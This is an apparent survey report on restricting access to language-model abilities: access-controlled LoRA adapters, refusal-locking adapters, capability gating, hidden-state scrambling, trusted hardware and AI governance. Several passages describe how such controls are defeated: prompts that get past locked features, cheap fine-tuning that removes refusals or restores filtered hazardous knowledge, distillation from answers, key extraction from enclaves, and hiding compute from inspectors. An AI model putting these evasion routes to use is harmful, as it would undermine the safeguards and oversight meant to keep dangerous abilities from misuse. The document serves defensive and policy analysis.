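| The service switches off parts of the weights | No, the user can switch them back on |
| The service scrambles the model's internal state | No, the user can remove the scrambling step |
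| The owner removes part of the weights and keeps it in trusted hardware | Partly, but retraining can repair much of the damage |
| The owner encrypts the adapter | Yes, until the user gets the key, and after that only if a TEE keeps it from the user |
| The owner never supplies the weights for the task | Yes, though the user can try to train replacements |

### Choosing an adapter at login

*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes IBM's open-source secure-inference gateway. A company trains one adapter for each body of confidential data, such as finance or engineering, and keeps the adapters on its own servers with a shared base model. Each request carries a signed token that identifies the user. The gateway looks up the user's role, department and clearance, determines which adapters they may use, and picks the one whose description best matches the prompt.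 If no permitted adapter fits, the base model answers alone. An engineer who asks for database code might get examples from the company's own software, while a contractor with the same question gets general programming advice.

IBM's worked example, *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and three adapters trained on IBM product manuals. One user may use the adapters for two kinds of server, and a second user may use only the adapter for storage systems. When the second user asks about a mainframe, the base model answers. The example shows that the routing works but does not measure answer quality. Anyone can also download the adapters from Hugging Face, so the gateway controls only who may use them through this service.

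The gateway blocks unauthorised users from restricted adapters only when their requests pass through it. An administrator who can contact the model server directly can request any adapter by name, so Venkatesh and colleagues' claim that unauthorised users cannot reach a restricted adapter under any circumstances does not hold for direct access.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines what such a service must guarantee. Each answer may use only the general weights and the weights trained on data the user is allowed to see. The service keeps the list of permissions, so users cannot edit their own. If a user has several permissions, the service can merge the matching adapters or use one trained on the combined data. *AC-LoRA*, another system for company chatbots, also chooses several adapters by permission and similarity to the question.

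Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure called access advantage for checking a service from outside. An auditor asks questions about one subject and compares the scores with and without permission for it. If a hospital's service answers 70% of radiology questions correctly with the radiology adapter and 40% with only the billing adapter, the advantage is 0.3. They tested the measure on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four public datasets. A small advantage may mean that the service leaks, or that the base model could already answer questions on the subject, in which case withholding the adapter does little to restrict access.

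### Adapters that make a model refuse

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for chatbot companies that want to sell features such as mathematics or coding separately. The base model already has every feature. When a customer logs in, the service looks up what they have bought and attaches an adapter to lock each of the other features. There is no password for unlocking features that customers could share or have stolen.

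The developers train each locking adapter to make the model give a fixed apology to questions that need the adapter's feature. During training, the software searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it answer anyway, then trains the adapter to make the model refuse despite them. A second part of the training penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

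Serving a customer who has bought only one feature requires several locking adapters at once. When He and colleagues combined them with standard methods, the model often refused everything, including what the customer had paid for. They solved this by limiting the strength of the combination. For each layer, they find the spectral norm of each adapter's ΔW, which is the most that ΔW can stretch any input. If the norm of the sum is more than τ times the largest single norm, they scale the sum down to that limit. They choose τ, a number between 0 and 1, by testing which value keeps the locked features locked without affecting the others.

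The tests covered four features (mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge) on DeepSeek-7B-Math and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only database queries on DeepSeek-7B-Coder. Every locked feature scored zero. Prompts written to get round the refusals succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, compared with up to 97% for a model locked with a password.

He and colleagues report a loss of no more than 7% for paying customers, measured in percentage points. The worst case was a customer of the Llama model who had bought mathematics but not database queries or general knowledge. Their mathematics score was 21%, compared with 28% for the unlocked model, a relative drop of a quarter. The general-knowledge test includes mathematics questions, and an adapter trained to refuse those also interferes with mathematics.

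Locking more features causes more interference. With seven of eight features locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, the score on the remaining one, philosophy, fell from 49% to 34%, and the model still answered about a tenth of the law and psychology questions it should have refused. This was a hard case because five of the eight features came from the same general-knowledge test. On a compressed version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, locking three features lowered the general-knowledge score from 81% to 75%.

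None of this works on a customer's own machine. The customer can detach a locking adapter in 0.02 seconds and be left with the complete model. Encrypting the adapter would not help, because the customer does not want to run it. He et al. claim protection only for a service whose users never see the weights.

A later system, also called LOCKET, has a different purpose. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes two adapters, one that reveals personal details from the training data and one that hides them. A secret token at the start of the prompt selects the revealing adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also assume that attackers see only the service's answers. Someone with the files could attach the revealing adapter without the token.

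### Refusing a task and lacking the weights for it

A locking adapter makes a model refuse to do mathematics, but the weights that do mathematics are still there. A base model that was never trained on a hospital's radiology reports has no corresponding weights to unlock. The two may look the same to a user, who gets no useful answer from either.

Further training can distinguish a model whose knowledge of a subject has been suppressed from one that never learned it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 800 million weights on about half a million tokens of a subject they did badly on. Some of the models had learned the subject before the researchers applied an "unlearning" method to suppress it, and the fine-tuning restored most of what they had lost. Models that had never trained on the subject improved much less.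 With far more data they would probably learn it too, since anyone can teach a model a subject from scratch.

The same experiments included ordinary LoRA adapters. The researchers trained a base model on data that excluded four specialist subjects, including virology and the programming language Lisp, and then trained an adapter for each. The base model with one adapter performed about as well as a model trained on only the general data and that subject. Without the adapter, it was about as weak on the subject as a model that had never seen the data. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

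If the public base model can already read X-rays fairly well, encrypting a radiology adapter keeps only the improvement from unlicensed users. The adapter's owner can withhold the whole skill only if the base model never learned it, and few owners control what the base model learns.

Roland and colleagues also propose their own method, GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer. During training, data on a subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the shared weights, so deleting the module removes most of the skill. Several GRAM modules worked well together, whereas adding several adapters together usually made each of them worse. GRAM also worked better than adapters with unlabelled data. When half the training data had no subject label, the GRAM model without its modules was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the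 way through training. A base model without its adapters was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it had learned the subjects from the unlabelled half.

A developer could delete the modules before releasing the model, so that users could not switch them back on. Separating a forbidden subject from a permitted one is harder when the two overlap. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text. They did not test how well the models carried out tasks, or what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions.

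### Switching off parts of the weights

A service can also keep one complete model and use less of it for some users. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, replace a weight matrix with a product BA. This resembles an adapter, but here the product stands for the whole matrix. They then train the model so that it still works with only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

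W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here Bᵢ is a column of B and Aᵢ is the matching row of A. Lowering g removes terms from the end of the sum, and raising it puts them back. In tests on Pythia-1B, a small open model, lower values of g hurt performance on hard problems before easy ones.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, set g separately for each matrix. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B has 84 adjustable matrices with ten levels each, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations. A search program looks for a combination, called a profile, that weakens the model on one subject but not on others. The service stores a single set of weights for all users and a profile for each user, which it applies after the user logs in.

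They used half the questions in each test to choose profiles to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and then measured the results once on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on that half, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Profile | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related college subjects | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
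| Against biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Against chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Against cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| All three together | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

These effects are too small for access control. The full model answered about 65% of the biology questions correctly, and the biology profile lowered this to about 61%, while guessing would give 25%. The profiles were also not very selective. The cybersecurity profile lowered the biology score as much as the biology profile did, and slightly raised the cybersecurity score. The chemistry profile seemed to remove 16 points on the questions used for the search but removed only 5.3 on the second half, which shows why the second half was necessary.

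Vanagas and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal state. If a profile only hid the answers, the model's score would fall much further than the classifier's. They compared this gap with the gap in a full model that retained the knowledge but could not give the right answers because they had swapped its answer letters. The biology profile's gap was 13% of the full model's, and the cybersecurity profile's was −5%. They conclude that the profiles remove knowledge instead of hiding it. The evidence is thin, because the biology profile suppressed little on these questions and the cybersecurity profile suppressed nothing. The chemistry classifier was too weak for a firm conclusion.

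### Why security composes and utility does not

The full title of the September 2026 paper ends "Security Composes, Utility Does Not", a claim about a user under two restrictions at once. Security means that a forbidden subject stays suppressed, and utility means that the permitted ones still work. For each matrix, the service applies the lower of the two profiles' levels, so the user never has more of the model than either profile allows.

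Vanagas and colleagues prove that if using less of the model never improves its answers, a subject that one profile suppresses must stay suppressed when the service adds another. They also show that this condition does not always hold. When they lowered one matrix at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points. But when they combined profiles, no combination reversed more than 2.4 points of suppression on the second half of the questions, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

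Permitted skills have no such guarantee. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a history question 10 points above the best wrong one, and the biology and chemistry profiles each cut this lead by 6 points. With either profile alone, the right answer still leads by 4 points, but with both it trails by 2 and the model gets the question wrong. If every history question were like this, each profile would look harmless when tested alone, but the two together would reduce accuracy on them to zero. Testing the profiles separately therefore can't put a limit on the damage from combining them.

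The result was similar in SmolLM2-1.7B, the second model in the study. No single profile changed the score on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A service would have to test every combination of restrictions it planned to use.

Restrictions that hold for each user alone can fail when users cooperate. A user barred from biology can pass a biology question to someone barred only from chemistry. In every subject, the group is at least as capable as its most capable member, so if users might share accounts, the service has to judge its profiles by what the whole group can do.

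Users who hold the weights can set every level back to the maximum. Vanagas and colleagues also accept that further training removes the gates, and they limit their claims to users who can only send queries. Rauba and colleagues warn that even these users might recover suppressed abilities with carefully chosen prompts.

### Scrambling the hidden state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses a secret key in two ways. First, it trains an adapter on two versions of each example. One begins with a key and ends with the proper answer, and the other has no key and ends with a marker for a blocked request. Second, it adds a step that acts on the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed so far) just before the last layer turns that state into scores for the next token. Without the right key, this step shuffles the numbers, flips some of their signs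 and applies several reflections, so the scores are meaningless. With the key, the software reverses the transformation. K-OTG scrambles only the hidden state and leaves the stored weights readable, unlike permutation locks, which shuffle the weights themselves.

The service keeps the model, the adapter and the secret that generates the scrambling. If a user has no key, the service normally returns the blocked marker without running the model. The scrambling is therefore a backup to an ordinary access check.

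Khan tested K-OTG on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with separate keys for general questions, code and mathematics. The right key worked for 91–96% of prompts and a wrong one for at most 10%. With K-OTG, authorised users got about 40% fewer tokens per second. The fine-tuning improved the models' summaries, but Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 94% to 67%, while Qwen's rose from 35% to 40%. Each test had only about 20 questions, so the differences in mathematics may be partly chance.

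Khan assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling step and describes K-OTG as practical access control, not cryptographic secrecy. On a hospital's own server, an administrator could delete the step from the program. The prompt would still need to start with a key, but a licensed hospital has one, and that key would keep working after the licence ended.

### Removing part of the base model

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these schemes meant for devices that the user controls. It damages the base model before distributing it and puts the missing part into the authorised adapters. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard method, to split each weight matrix W into components of decreasing strength, then removes the strongest few, usually four. The device receives only W − L, where L is the removed part.

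An authorised adapter has to supply both L and its own contribution BA. The owner splits this sum again. The strongest components become the restoration key K, and the rest, R, goes into the adapter file. The model then calculates with

(W − L) + R + K = W + BA

because R + K = L + BA. The device stores the damaged base model and the adapter file in the open. Ahn and colleagues assume that K is in trusted hardware such as a TEE.

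With the key, the models performed as well as before, apart from tiny rounding errors. Without it, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced shapeless pictures, GPT-2 repeated the same few characters, and Llama 3 became almost useless at predicting text. The overhead for authorised users was below 1%, although the phone test covered only the middle part of the image model because the whole model did not fit in memory.

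An attacker can try to repair the damage by retraining. The removal lowered the score for how well Stable Diffusion's pictures match their descriptions from 0.267 to about 0.118, and fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. Ahn and colleagues consider this far below the original, but the retraining recovered about three quarters of the loss. They claim practical resistance to attacks of this kind, not the secrecy that a cipher provides, and they exclude leaked keys and physical attacks.

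The key also has to leave the trusted hardware for an ordinary GPU to use it, which exposes it in the same way as decrypt-at-load. If the hardware multiplied by K itself, the device's owner could still work out K, just as the operator could work out an adapter in PKUS.

LoREnc is a poor choice for an adapter whose base model is public. This follows from the design, though Ahn and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the strongest component of W has strength 100, and the adapter adds one of strength 2 in an unrelated direction. The owner removes the component of strength 100 from the base model, combines it with the adapter, and then moves the stronger of the two into the key. The component of strength 2 stays in the adapter file. It is the whole adapter, and anyone can add it to a fresh copy of the public model. In a real model the directions overlap a little, so the copy would be slightly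 inaccurate, but fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its strongest components contribute. The owner would do better to encrypt the whole adapter.

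## What sealing can and cannot do for AI governance

Most adapter owners are interested in sealed weights because they want to be paid. Governments and AI developers are interested because some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are valuable to trusted organisations but dangerous in the wrong hands. Several proposals would use encryption and trusted hardware to control who gets these abilities.

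### Leased models and vetted users

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, a demonstration of leasing a valuable model to a borrower the owner does not trust. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful AI. The owner ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX processor. The processor's enclave receives the weights only after attestation. Before every query, the enclave checks the borrower's remaining quota with the owner's server. If the quota has run out, or the owner has switched off the owner's server, the enclave does not answer.

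A borrower who disconnects the machine loses the model immediately, whereas a lease would let the model run until the lease expired. The drawback is that the borrower needs a working connection to the owner for every answer. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The public instructions run it on a rented Microsoft machine, so they do not test a borrower who owns the server and is willing to open it. Mithril calls the project a proof of concept and no longer maintains BlindAI, the software it is built on.

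A supplier could also run its model on a customer's own machines, for example in a ministry that cannot send documents to a foreign company. Nvidia has published guidance for this, and OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a proposed standard for the terms. Trusted hardware is already in commercial use, but often to hide the user's data from the company that provides the service. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites private AI products from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil as examples. It is harder to hide the company's model from a customer who owns the machine.

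Some products also give hazardous abilities only to vetted users, but they run on the developers' servers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can look for weaknesses in compiled programs. OpenAI offered it through a programme it was expanding to thousands of verified professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security teams, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face.

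Roland and colleagues suggest that a provider could switch on their modules or adapters for hazardous subjects only in authorised deployments. Vanagas and colleagues propose gated models for a similar purpose, and these also have to stay with the provider. Sending a sealed hazardous adapter to a vetted laboratory would combine these ideas with the licensing methods above. Public documents describe the parts of such a system, but not a working product.

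### From controlling a file to controlling an ability

A licence for a sealed adapter controls a file. It controls the ability itself only if five further things are true:

- The base model cannot already do the task.
- Other people cannot cheaply train an equivalent adapter.
- The readable weights stay inside the enclave.
- Whoever holds the key applies the agreed rules.
- The adapter's answers do not let others copy the ability.

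A business can tolerate some failures, because the radiology adapter is worth licensing as long as most hospitals find it cheaper to pay for it than to copy it or train their own. But a single failure may be enough to spread a capability that could help someone cause mass harm, because whoever obtains it can publish it.

### What the base model already knows

The best evidence that a base model can lack an ability comes from removing the subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch without documents related to hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the models still showed substantial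 resistance. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The most favourable setting for a sealed adapter is a base model trained on data that excludes the adapter's subject. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the performance gap between filtered and ordinary models on the excluded subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. If that trend continues, withholding an adapter for one of those subjects would deny more capability to users of a larger model.

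However, few adapter owners train their own base model, and removing knowledge from a finished one is hard. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model so that the developer can delete them. After deletion, but before a further clean-up stage, the remaining model still scored 64.3% on a test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%.

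A model can also use information that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, raises the same problem with online search tools. If an adapter mostly contains facts from published papers, a user without a licence may do nearly as well by giving the base model the papers.

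Sealing an adapter gives even less control if the adapter mainly makes a model more willing to help. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber partly to refuse fewer requests, and it can still restrict access to that model because outsiders do not have the weights of GPT-5.4. If a public base model already has the skill, anyone could train away its refusals and would not need the licensed adapter.

### The cost of training a substitute

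Removing refusals is cheap. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, estimates that instruction-tuning a base model takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as the short attacks it considers. Those attacks therefore take just under two GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a short attack costs less than $6 and instruction-tuning costs $1,500 to $7,680.

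Teaching a model a subject takes more computing, but still not much. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about three and a half hours at full speed. In practice it might take several times as long, which a small company or a determined individual could still afford. O'Brien and colleagues say that running an attack for a few thousand more steps would add very little to its cost.

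Good training data is a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge data sets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to collect than their relatively harmless substitute. Data is also a bigger obstacle for ordinary adapters. A start-up may struggle to obtain thousands of radiologist-labelled scans, but a large hospital has them in its archive and could train its own adapter.

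According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning its open model gpt-oss-120b with the company's own advanced training tools. The model did not reach the threshold OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Some abilities are evidently hard to add to a base model that is too weak. But this model dates from August 2025, and a stronger one may need much less fine-tuning to reach the threshold.

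O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. An owner who seals a hazardous adapter today may therefore control the ability only until somebody releases a base model that already has it or can learn it from a modest amount of data. That delay can still be useful, for example if it gives defenders time to repair the software flaws that a cyber adapter could find.

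### Copying an ability from its answers

A licensee can copy an ability without access to the weights by training another model on the licensed model's outputs, a method called distillation. The enclave doesn't prevent this, because it has to return answers to be useful.

Adapters on public base models seem especially easy to copy. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, tested this on five image classifiers, each a public vision model with a LoRA adapter. They did not have the original training images. They allowed themselves 10,000 queries and trained substitute adapters on synthetic images, using either the same base model or a different one:

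| Task | Accuracy of the original | Copy with the same base model | Copy with a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| General objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

When the attackers used the same base model, their copies kept 83–97% of the original's accuracy. Part of that accuracy probably came from the public model and the category names, which the attackers already had. Choosing a category from a list is also simpler than writing a radiology report, so a language adapter might take many more queries to copy. Even so, a busy hospital could send an adapter 10,000 scans in its normal work without raising suspicion.

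Distillation on a much larger scale is now a political issue. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. According to the three US agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers and used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. Moonshot AI, one of the six, allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Claude Fable 5, a model that the US government had for a time barred foreign nationals from using. Most of the American models that the agencies name have unpublished weights, so if the agencies are right, keeping the weights secret did not prevent others from training on the models' answers.

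Query limits and altered answers can make copying harder. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that the same defence can look effective or useless depending on how many requests the attacker may send and how many different prompts they have. Before relying on a defence, an owner should therefore ask how many queries it can withstand. A limit low enough to prevent copying could be too low for a hospital that needs the adapter every day.

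### Why attestation does not settle what may leave

Attestation helps a broker decide whether to give a machine the key, but not whether that machine should release a particular answer. After passing every check, the hospital's enclave might return one diagnosis, or 50,000 diagnoses with the exact probability of every possible disease. The attestation report would be the same in both cases, although the 50,000 diagnoses would be far more useful for training a copy of the model.

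*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a separate check on each release of sensitive information, such as detailed probabilities or the model's internal activations. The enclave computes the result but holds it back while a protected component checks who asked for it, where it is going, what kind of information it contains and how much the recipient has already received. A rollback-resistant counter keeps the running total, and the enclave refuses any release that would push it over the limit.

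The check has to cover every way data can leave the enclave, because a limit on the main interface achieves little if a debugging tool or a direct connection to the GPU can deliver the same data. The design also does not restrict ordinary answers, and Das accepts that anyone who may lawfully collect them can still train on them. The proposal is an individual's draft with no official standing, and it does not define a protocol that a developer could implement directly. If a hospital needs only the diagnosis, the owner could get much of the benefit by having the approved software return nothing else.

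### The power of whoever holds the keys

A key broker can enforce good rules or bad ones, and its operator may have to obey a government. Access can change quickly, as it did in June 2026. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

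The government had grounds for concern, since Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. Critics thought the response was mistaken. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon. Stamos found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the directive cut off customers while attackers could still get the same ability from other models. By October, Anthropic again listed a Fable model, version 5.1, as generally available.

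It can also be unclear who qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to advanced models. A key broker would not remove this uncertainty, because someone must decide who is on the list before software can apply it. Some rules also depend on facts a broker cannot check. It can verify that a request comes from a licensed hospital, but not whether the person at the keyboard is a foreign national.

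The companies in these cases hosted the models, but sealed adapters would be subject to the same orders. If every customer had a 24-hour lease, a government that controlled the broker could cut them all off within a day. A regulator would want that power if an adapter turned out to help people make weapons, but it also gives a hospital in another country a reason to avoid depending on the adapter. If the adapter were openly published, its owner could not recall it, so the hospital would be protected but the regulator would have no remedy.

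Dividing control of the key among three independent organisations, any two of which can approve a release, prevents any one of them from giving the adapter away or withholding it. This works only if the three are truly independent, and companies in one country may not be, because they could all receive the same government order. The licence should also state who may withdraw it, on what grounds and with how much notice, so that a customer knows the risk before building a service on the adapter.

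### The dispute over trusted hardware

Gloria Z makes one of the fuller cases for using TEEs in governance, in a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share the post's views. An enclave could be restricted to software that applies access rules, filters dangerous requests and keeps a log. An auditor would check the attestation and the software without reading anyone's conversations, so regulators could enforce safety rules without mass surveillance. Companies already have a commercial reason to build most of this, because customers want private AI services. The same method could show citizens that their government was following its own rules.

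Commercial confidential computing mainly has to resist an operator who wants to cut corners. In an international agreement, however, the operator may be a state that owns the data centre, employs skilled engineers and can put pressure on chip makers. In the post, Gloria Z argues that such an opponent could extract keys from the memory connection fairly easily, and the attacks with cheap interposers support this view. A supplier should therefore assume that a determined state can get the weights out of a machine it owns.

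RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* is more optimistic on this point. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel and AMD do not promise this for their server processors, so the owner of a valuable adapter should not rely on the claim. The guide is useful as a list of available products, which includes Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It also warns against using AICert, another Mithril project, in production, because the software was still under development in August 2025.

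States also have reason to distrust the chip makers, because anyone who can certify attestation keys could in principle forge reports. A country that leased an American model on American chips would have to trust that Intel, AMD or Nvidia had not helped the US government forge them. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country, and suggests involving keys from several parties. That would make forgery harder, but states would still have to trust some of those parties.

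Outside audit could reduce that need, but hardware is difficult to audit, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem overall. Anyone can compare a running program with a reproducible build, but outsiders usually cannot inspect a chip's design or the factory that makes it. Letting an inspector into the factory helps only those who trust the inspector. OpenTitan, Caliptra and other projects publish open designs for security chips, some of which are already used in commercial products. Open designs are easier to check, but manufacturing remains largely opaque.

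An attestation report covers only one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one beside it with different software. This does not expose a sealed adapter, because the broker will not give the second machine the key. But it is a serious problem for an agreement that limits which models a country may run or train at all. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could hide 1% of its capacity and use it to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. A treaty that MIRI has proposed includes 10²⁴ operations as a limit.

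Training an adapter is far harder to notice. O'Brien and colleagues' largest fine-tuning attack used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/80,000 of that limit. Inspectors who monitor large training runs would almost certainly miss someone training a substitute for a sealed adapter. Trusted hardware can restrict the use of a particular adapter, but it cannot show whether an equivalent exists elsewhere.

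### What laws and official guidance ask for

US policy in 2026 has focused more on who may use a model than on how its weights are sealed. The executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the government to examine advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, and described companies' participation as voluntary. The directive on Anthropic's models was binding in practice, but it restricted who could use them and did not require enclaves.

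The security agencies' advisory on distillation recommends three immediate actions: detecting suspicious accounts and requests, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies. None involves sealed weights or trusted hardware, which is sensible because the agencies are dealing with people who copy answers.

RAND's guide comes closest to recommending the hardware described here, but it is voluntary advice from a research institute. None of these documents creates a legal duty to encrypt an adapter or run it in a TEE. An owner who sells abroad would still have to check export controls and the EU's AI Act, and a hospital would have to check the rules on medical devices and patient data. A contract or an insurer could require a TEE even where the law does not.
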